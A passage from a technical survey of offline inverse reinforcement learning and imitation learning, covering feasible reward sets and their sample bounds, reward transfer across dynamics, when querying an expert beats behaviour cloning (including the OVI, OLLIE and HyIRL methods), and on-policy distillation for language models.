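| *TROFI* | A reward network fitted to rankings | Whoever ranked the trajectories |

### The feasible reward set

Behaviour in one environment cannot identify a unique reward, so much recent theory is about recovering the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits the expert's behaviour. The older definition of this set requires the expert's action to be optimal in every state. *Offline Inverse RL* relaxes this requirement because a log has no data on what the expert would do in states the expert never reaches. Its definition requires only that the expert's policy have the highest expected return from the start.

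Checking whether a reward belongs to this set still requires knowing where the expert's rejected actions lead. When the log does not show this, the learner can only bracket the feasible set between two others:

- The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that fit the expert under every transition model consistent with the log.
- The super-feasible set contains the rewards that fit under at least one such model.

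The paper proves that these are the tightest learnable bounds, and that all three sets coincide when the log covers everything.

Suppose the expert's true reward on the toy road is 1 for staying on the road, 1.5 for swerving and 0 in the ditch. The expert stays on the road because a swerve forfeits all later rewards. If the log contains only expert driving, this reward is in the super-feasible set but not in the sub-feasible set, because the log does not rule out that a swerving car lands back on the road, in which case swerving at every step would earn more. Adding one logged swerve into the ditch puts the reward in the sub-feasible set too. Even if the car could climb out one step later, repeated swerving would earn 1.5 every two steps, compared with 2 for staying on the road.

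The same thing happens whenever a deterministic expert's demonstrations are the only data. Every reward in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in that state. A learner can therefore never be certain that the expert gave up immediate reward for later reward, although such trade-offs are the main reason to want a reward function. *Offline Inverse RL* concludes that this brings IRL closer to behaviour cloning. The restriction no longer applies in a state if the learner knows where one rejected action leads, provided it leads somewhere different from the expert's action.

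#### How much data the two sets require

The paper's simpler algorithm, IRLO, estimates the transitions by counting and computes both sets from the result. To bring both within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ, it needs at most about this many trajectories from the expert (N_E) and from the logging policy (N_D), up to logarithmic factors:

N_E = ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p_E))

N_D = (H³ Z ln(1/δ) / ε²) (ln(1/δ) + S_max) + ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p_D))

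H is the number of steps, Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the logging policy can reach, and S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. The smallest non-zero probability of reaching a combination is p_E for the expert and p_D for the logging policy. The error ε is the average difference in reward over the log plus the largest difference outside it, after rescaling.

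The number of expert demonstrations needed, N_E, does not depend on ε, because seeing a deterministic expert act once in a state is enough to learn its action there. If the rarest combination has a 1% chance of appearing in a trajectory, about 300 demonstrations will include it at least once with 95% probability.

IRLO's estimated sets may include rewards that do not fit or omit some that do. A second algorithm, PIRLO, considers every transition model that the data do not confidently rule out. With high probability, its smaller set contains only rewards that fit, and its larger set contains every reward that fits. A user can therefore check whether a proposed reward fits, though the data may be insufficient to tell. This guarantee adds a term proportional to H⁶/ε² to the bound on N_D. For a 20-step task, H⁶ is 64 million, but no matching lower bound shows that this much data is necessary.

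More data of the same kind reduces the errors in the two sets, but only wider coverage can close the gap between them.

Zhao and colleagues instead estimate the reward that their formula gives for each choice of V and A. They subtract a penalty where data are scarce, so that the estimate never exceeds the true value and a planner doesn't favor poorly recorded actions. With S states, the number of trajectories needed grows as H⁴SC/ε² times a factor for the variety of V under consideration, where C is an average version of the concentrability coefficient. They describe the problem as no harder than ordinary offline reinforcement learning, but their theorem covers only accuracy for a given V and A and doesn't help find the expert's V and A.

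### Choosing one reward from the set

Training a policy requires choosing a single reward. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the average of the feasible set. Because the set is unbounded, they first restrict it with limits that do not favour any policy in advance.

For a deterministic expert, the average reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in each state the expert visits. For a maximum-entropy expert, it is ln πE(a | s), the first row of the table above. Demonstrations alone are enough to estimate either one, but both reward repeating the expert's actions, because averaging over all the possible goals removes the information about which goal the expert had. When Lazzati and Metelli planned with these rewards in a grid where every arrow action moved the agent the opposite way,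 the resulting policies tried to replay the demonstrated actions, whereas an expert walking towards a goal would have reversed them.

A more cautious option is to choose whatever does best under the least favourable reward in the set. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops this approach for comparing two policies. Its framework also measures how much the ambiguity reduces performance in a given application.

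### Several imperfect demonstrators

Extra demonstrators can narrow the feasible set even if none of them is an expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assumed that each demonstrator k comes with an upper bound ε_k on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. A reward r is feasible if it respects all the bounds:

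max_d Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − Σ d_k(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ ε_k for every k

The maximum is over all occupancies that some policy could produce, and d_k is the demonstrator's own occupancy. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible rewards never grows. It is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends a share α of the time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and has a bound below α divided by the number of pairs visited before.

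They also bound how badly the truly optimal policy can score under any reward left in the set. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. The other doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators must vary enough that every badly wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's constraint.

The experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, which fits the pooled behaviour, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. This measure is too lenient because a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero. Constant rewards are always in the feasible set, so to avoid them the method picks the reward that best separates the demonstrators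 from a poor baseline policy.

A second experiment does penalise uninformative rewards. Five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score tool calls from their examples. The model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. A constant reward would get 50%, and the maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32%. The method's weak point in practice is that someone has to supply or tune the bounds ε_k.

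### Demonstrations under different dynamics

Recording the same expert with the door locked as well would remove the ambiguity. How often the expert tries to move would reveal the difference between the two rewards in A, which determines Φ(B) − Φ(A). A rate of 5% would point to the first row of the table and 17% to the last. The only remaining unknown would be a constant added to every reward, which changes no policy.

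*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that demonstrations from at least two sufficiently different environments can yield a reward that transfers to any dynamics. Demonstrations from a single environment support transfer only to small changes in the dynamics.

Which environments to use is the subject of Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner has a fixed collection of environments with known dynamics, and proceeds as follows:

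1. Ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn, until the reward estimate is reliable.
2. For each environment, calculate how strongly its optimal policy would react to those changes in the reward that the data have not yet ruled out.
3. Ask for the next demonstration where the reaction is strongest, update the estimate and return to step 2.

After the first phase, the loss within the collection shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. A new environment may add an error that no number of demonstrations can remove, if the best policy there depends on aspects of the reward that the collection as a whole does not reveal.

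Villin and colleagues tested the learned rewards on 1,000 unseen environments with 20 states and five actions. Every method had 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss over these environments, multiplied by 100, for two training collections of ten environments.

| Method | Environments that all differ about equally | Environments that differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
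| Active choice, both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

The reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a cloned policy used unchanged. This contradicts the usual argument for IRL, at least in these small random environments, and is what we would expect from the shaping example. GAIL's discriminator did worst as a reward for new policies. The benefit came from varied demonstrations, and choosing them actively mattered mainly when some environments were much more informative than others.

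In a related test, the learner often picked mazes with no reachable goal. When the expert wanders at random through one of these mazes, the learner can infer that all the ordinary squares are worth the same.

The learner asks for demonstrations, so this is not strictly offline learning. But Villin and colleagues describe a variant that selects all the environments in advance, so someone could collect the demonstrations in one batch.

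### Transfer tests without new interaction

Few studies learn a reward offline and then use it to train a policy under changed dynamics. Tran and colleagues find that evidence of transfer across transport networks is still limited. Zeng and colleagues applied a learned reward to another log, but the environment stayed the same. In the better-known robot tests, the new policy trains by acting in the changed simulator. *f-IRL* (2020) and *OPIRL* (2021) follow AIRL's transfer tests in this way, and *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) retrains policies for a million steps after altering physical properties such as body mass. *f-IRL* also reports that its runs of AIRL could not match the published result, so even the online evidence is somewhat uncertain.

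*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest offline test. The experiment used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations. The expert's data came from the original simulator. The new policy had to work in a version with altered clinical dynamics, a different discount factor and a different degree of randomness. It learned from 25,000 logged episodes without rewards.

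To choose among the feasible rewards, they fixed the reward for giving no treatment in every state. This is the same device as in the last two rows of the two-state table. They then compared three ways of estimating the rest. The modular method recovers the reward first and plans with it afterwards, so any error left in the first step goes straight into the second. The coupled method solves both problems together, which cancels the leading effect of that error. A third version starts from the modular solution and learns a joint correction. With 2,500 expert episodes and the least random target policy, the results were:

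| Method | Loss compared with the best policy | Squared error in action values | Squared error in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0.171 | 5.41 | 5.63 |
| Coupled | 0.168 | 3.17 | 4.76 |
| Modular with joint correction | 0.168 | 3.26 | 18.62 |

Coupling cut the error in the action values by about 40% but reduced the policy's loss by only 2%. The corrected version recovered by far the worst reward, but its policy was as good as any. A good policy in a new environment is therefore weak evidence that the learner found the right reward, even when the simulator's true reward is available for comparison.

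Hao and colleagues compared these methods only with each other, so their experiment does not show whether transferring the reward works better than copying the expert's policy into the altered simulator. They also took the reward for no treatment as given. In a real hospital, somebody would have to justify that choice, and the two-state table shows that fixing the reward of a different action can lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change. The guarantee for the coupled method also requires the expert's data to cover the states and actions that the best policy visits in the new environment. The more that policy differs from the expert's, the less likely the old demonstrations are to cover them.

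## What interaction adds that a log cannot replace

When old demonstrations do not cover the situations a policy will face, someone has to collect new data. The literature often uses "interaction" for two different ways of doing this: running the policy in the environment to see where its actions lead, and asking the expert what they would do in a given state. Suppose a car can get out of the ditch in reverse gear. Running the swerving policy shows that swerves end in the ditch, and asking the expert shows that the driver should then reverse. Without the expert's answer, the learner has to find the manoeuvre by trial and error or learn never to swerve.

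GAIL and AIRL run the policy but use no expert input beyond the original demonstrations. DAgger runs the policy and also collects new input from the expert. In practice, researchers often have access to the environment or the expert, but not both. A researcher can load an old travel diary into a traffic simulator even if the household has moved away and can no longer be questioned. A surgeon can answer questions about a patient, but letting an untrained policy operate on that patient would be unacceptable.

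### When asking the expert adds nothing

For years, the main argument for questioning the expert was that it stops errors from compounding. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the apparent advantage came from a loose analysis of cloning. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the learner chooses from a finite class Π of policies that contains the expert's, and no run can earn more than R_max in total. With n demonstrations, cloning with the logarithmic loss then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

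J(πE) − J(π) ≤ 8 R_max ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J is the expected total reward without discounting. The length of the task matters only through R_max and the size of Π. The proof has four steps:

1. Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations brings the learner's distribution over whole trajectories close to the expert's.
2. With a deterministic expert, this limits the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choices at any point in a run.
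3. That probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is driving, because their runs are identical up to the first disagreement.
4. A run with no disagreement costs nothing, and a run with one costs at most R_max.

Step 3 switches from the expert's states to the learner's without loosening the bound, whereas the same switch in the older analysis loosened it by a factor of the task's length.

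Foster and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. In an environment with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every algorithm loses at least a constant times H/n, where H is the number of steps. This holds even if the algorithm queries the expert throughout training, knows the transitions, and can recover from any mistake by losing only one point. So no interactive method can beat cloning for every policy class. If the expert randomises, the loss shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, and querying the expert does not change that rate either.

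With rescaled rewards, the clone's loss did not grow with task length on Walker2d or the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complicated expert.

### What the result leaves out

The theorem assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example of what can happen when it cannot. The expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but its second action is simple and can repair any bad first move. An offline learner has to learn the complicated pattern. DAgger can take a wrong first action and then query the expert for the right action in the state it reaches. The number of runs it needs to match the expert's score does not depend on how complicated the first step is.

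DAgger also keeps its advantage when the learner fits a separate policy for each time step, as in the cliff example. Foster and colleagues consider this exception minor because almost all practical systems use the same network at every step.

Their comparison counts whole trajectories, which makes querying the expert look like more work. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead counts the states that the expert has to label. By that measure, a variant of DAgger that asks about one state per round provably beats cloning, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from. The paper also proposes a hybrid that starts from offline demonstrations. Both methods did consistently better than cloning on MuJoCo when labeling a queried state took only modestly more effort than demonstrating one.

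An interactive learner can also choose the states in which it queries the expert. In another of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert never visits a certain state, but its behaviour there would reveal which of two policies it follows. An algorithm that deliberately visits that state identifies the expert's policy within a few runs. DAgger does not, because it only queries the expert in states that its own policy happens to reach.

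### OVI: learning the expert's values instead of its choices

A learner that cannot represent the expert's policy may still represent the expert's value function. For example, a commuter might choose between two equally fast roads according to what is on the radio. Predicting the choice requires modeling what the radio plays, but the value function only has to record that both roads take 20 minutes. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* constructs a family of problems with this kind of irrelevant detail. Any policy class that covers all the experts in the family must be exponentially large, but a two-dimensional class of value functions is enough.

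The paper's algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning), uses the performance-difference lemma in the opposite direction from SPOIL. SPOIL averages the learner's values over the expert's states. OVI averages the expert's values over the learner's states:

J(πE) − J(π) = Σ_h E_π[Q_E(s_h, πE) − Q_E(s_h, π)]

Here Q_E is the expert's value function, and Q_E(s, π) is its average over the actions that π chooses in s. On the toy road with γ = 0.99, staying on the road has value 100 if the expert drives afterwards, and swerving has value 1. The learner swerves on 1% of road steps and spends about half of its discounted time on the road, so its average reward falls short by 0.01 × 99 × 0.50 ≈ 0.50, as expected.

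Q_E is unknown, but it does not change as the learner improves. The class F of candidate value functions therefore only has to contain this one function, whereas SPOIL's class has to contain the value function of every policy that the learner might produce. In exchange, OVI needs to know what the expert would do in the learner's states, which requires both kinds of query. It learns one time step at a time:

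1. Run the policy already learned for the earlier steps until it reaches step h, and ask the expert what to do there. Repeat this to collect a batch of states and answers.
2. Start with a policy for step h that chooses uniformly at random, and improve it on this batch by alternating between SPOIL's two updates, with Q chosen from F.
3. Average the policies from all the updates, and move on to step h + 1.

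The order matters because the states at step h depend only on the policies for earlier steps, which are already fixed. The batch therefore stays valid while the policy for step h changes.

To come within ε of the expert's score with probability 1 − δ, OVI needs at most about this many answers from the expert, up to logarithmic factors:

H⁵ R_max⁴ ln(A) ln(|F|/δ) / ε⁴

A is the number of actions. The size of the policy class does not appear in the bound. For a ten-step task with R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the powers of H and ε alone multiply to a billion, so the bound shows how the requirement scales but is not a practical estimate. The bound on the number of environment steps is the same, with one more factor of H.

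A variant called OVI+ reuses the expert's answers and collects fresh runs of the learner at each update. This reduces the number of answers to order H³ R_max² ln(|F|/δ)/ε², but the number of runs still grows as 1/ε⁴. OVI+ is therefore preferable when simulator runs are easy to collect and the expert has little time.

#### Why offline learners cannot do the same

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* also proves that OVI's assumption is too weak for offline learning. It constructs a family of two-step environments with about X states each, and a class of two value functions that always contains the expert's. Even with only two candidates, every offline algorithm needs at least order X/ε demonstrations in some environment in the family. In general, the number of demonstrations required grows with the smaller of the number of states and the complexity of the set of possible experts. OVI solves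 the same problems with one expert answer at a state outside the demonstrations.

Even unlimited demonstrations may not be enough for learners whose policies depend on the state and action only through learned values, such as IQ-Learn and SPOIL. In a two-step example, left and right are equally good at the start, and the expert always goes left. After a right turn, one of two actions earns a point and the other earns nothing, but the demonstrations do not show which. A policy based on values has to treat left and right alike, so it goes right half the time, guesses the next action, and loses a quarter of a point on average. More demonstrations do not help because the expert never goes right. Cloning would always go left and lose nothing. SPOIL's guarantee avoids this failure by assuming a richer class of value functions.

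Another of the paper's results is awkward for inverse reinforcement learning. Even if the learner knows the true reward exactly and can question the expert during its runs, it may need order X/ε rounds in a two-step problem. The reward shows which states are worth reaching but not which actions lead to them. The table shows when the amount of data can depend on the complexity of the learner's class instead of the number of states, for tasks of more than one step:

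| What the learner can represent | Demonstrations only | Expert answers on the learner's runs |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes, with OVI |
| The expert's policy | Yes, with cloning | Yes, with DAgger |

#### Shrinking the learner's network

The paper's experiments tested the theory on four simple control tasks. The trained experts had 64 units in each of two hidden layers, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Offline methods received ten expert trajectories, and interactive methods received ten rounds of answers on their own trajectories.

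With full-width networks, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but their scores fell as the networks shrank. OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI, particularly on CartPole and Acrobot. Only OVI both queries the expert, as DAgger does, and learns values, as SPOIL does, so the results suggest that the combination matters. However, the experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all time steps, which the theorem does not cover. Network width is also only a rough measure of what a learner can represent.

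On a separate synthetic problem, OVI approached the expert's score much faster than DAgger did, but its trajectories never became more like the expert's. It had found a different way to earn the same reward. This is fine if only the score matters, but a poor result if the goal is to predict what the expert will do.

### Offline training followed by a little interaction

The natural next step after offline training is to improve the policy with GAIL, but this takes more than the few real runs that most applications with a log could also do. A new discriminator makes the policy lose what it has learned unless the discriminator first trains on more than 100 real trajectories, and offline training was supposed to avoid that interaction.

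Yue and colleagues found that offline training can supply a suitable discriminator at no extra cost. Their method, OLLIE, starts from DemoDICE's objective with the penalty weight that leaves the expert's policy as the optimum. It removes the bias from random transitions with the identity

exp(A − 1) = max_y { A y − y ln y }

where A is the advantage from DemoDICE. The right-hand side is linear in A, so a single logged next state gives an unbiased estimate. The best y is also the occupancy ratio dπ/dD of the learned policy. OLLIE uses it as the weight for cloning each logged action.

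The offline stage therefore produces two ratios. A discriminator d between expert and logged data gives dE/dD = d/(1 − d), and y gives dπ/dD. Dividing one by the other gives dE/dπ, which is the ratio that GAIL's discriminator has to learn. If D is the probability that a pair came from the expert, then

D = 1 / (1 + y(1 − d)/d)

In the two-state example, when the learner stays in A with probability 0.8, the values for staying in A are d = 0.77 and y = 2.19, so D = 0.60. The reward is then 0.41, which a discriminator trained on the policy's real trajectories would also give.

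Yue and colleagues first compared the offline policies, using one expert trajectory for each simulated robot and ten for each task with a simulated hand. OLLIE had the best score in 20 of 24 combinations of task and log. On one of the other four, a HalfCheetah log from early training, it scored 44.8 against 87.5 for the best method. In the online stage, OLLIE avoided the initial drop and often reached the expert's level within ten episodes. It also learned two camera-based manipulation tasks that GAIL failed to learn from scratch.

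The formula's accuracy depends on the two ratios. The cloned network may behave differently from the weighted data, and neither ratio has any support outside the log. On the toy road, the combined discriminator would have no data about the ditch until the first real run went there. Yue and colleagues also acknowledge that the online stage shares GAIL's instability and its need for many new samples.

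### Pessimism as a way to explore less

Offline methods use pessimism to guard against errors that they cannot correct. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) instead use it to reduce interaction in online IRL, in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each new reward function gives the learner a new reinforcement learning problem, which may require a lot of exploration. In their example, the environment is a binary tree and the expert always turns left. A learned reward function might assign reward to the expert's endpoint and, by mistake, to one other. With 20 turns there are about a million endpoints, and an ordinary learner may have to search through all of them.

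The search is unnecessary, because a policy that stays near the expert's path can match the expert's score. Their method, HyIRL, repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy for the current reward with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, using the expert's data and all earlier runs.
2. Update the reward to separate the expert from the policies found so far.
3. Run the new policy and add its transitions to the data.

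In the tree, the offline algorithm gives right turns a low value because the data contain none. Runs in the real environment still provide the discriminator's negative examples and show how to recover from mistakes.

Wu and colleagues counted the rounds each version needed to reach 90% of the expert's score and stay there for five rounds. The baseline, soft actor-critic, also had the expert's data in its buffer.

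| Algorithm for the policy step | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (not pessimistic) | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

The four offline algorithms were faster in 14 of 16 cases, although Wu and colleagues tuned the algorithms' learning rates for each task and kept the baseline's fixed. The gap was larger on a maze task that requires real exploration, where HyIRL with CQL reached 97% of the expert's score, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for the baseline.

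Staying near the expert did not make the policies fragile. When the simulator replaced 1% of HalfCheetah's actions with random ones, HyIRL reached 107% of the expert's score and cloning reached 78%. Wu and colleagues caution that pessimism may be the wrong approach if the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and has to reach the goal by another route. OVI was designed for this situation.

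### Language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. Generating text with the model is therefore enough to show where its policy leads, so on-policy samples require computation but no outside environment.

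This removes the main obstacle to adversarial imitation from a fixed dataset. Sun and van der Schaar describe a version that uses the model's own responses as the discriminator's negative examples, and the model can produce new ones after every update. The negative result about learners given only the reward also does not apply, because the model can compute the state that follows each token.

The scarce resource is the expert. People who wrote a set of good answers cannot say how they would have continued each of the model's half-finished ones. A larger model can, and on-policy distillation makes use of this. A student model writes a response y, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. One version minimises

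E_{y∼πS}[Σ_i KL(πT(· | y_<i) ‖ πS(· | y_<i))]

where πS is the student, πT is the teacher and y_<i is the prompt and response before token i. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that this is the supervised learning problem inside DAgger, with the teacher's probabilities in place of single expert actions. In a November 2026 example, *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), a frozen teacher scores student continuations of up to 512 tokens, and training needs no check on whether the final answer is right.

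According to Foster and colleagues' theorem, these answers should add little if the student can represent the teacher's policy. A student much smaller than its teacher usually cannot, so distillation is a natural application for OVI. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* analyzes the case of a model that reasons step by step towards an answer that is either right or wrong. An earlier method treats the whole response as one action, so it has to search over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. OVI replaces this search with a separate update for each token. The paper leaves open whether this works for real language models.

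A teacher's answers may also be less useful where the student most needs them. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* that the student may write texts the teacher would rarely produce, and that this mismatch can grow as training continues. They generate the training texts from an approximate mixture of the two models' policies to keep them close to texts the teacher can continue well.

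A model can produce on-policy samples without an environment when it is only generating text. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) describes how a model's actions alternate with outside feedback when it works as an agent. If the model runs a command or sends a request to a website, it cannot determine the reply by generating more text. The agent needs a real or simulated environment to learn where its mistakes lead, and a teacher to learn how to recover from them.
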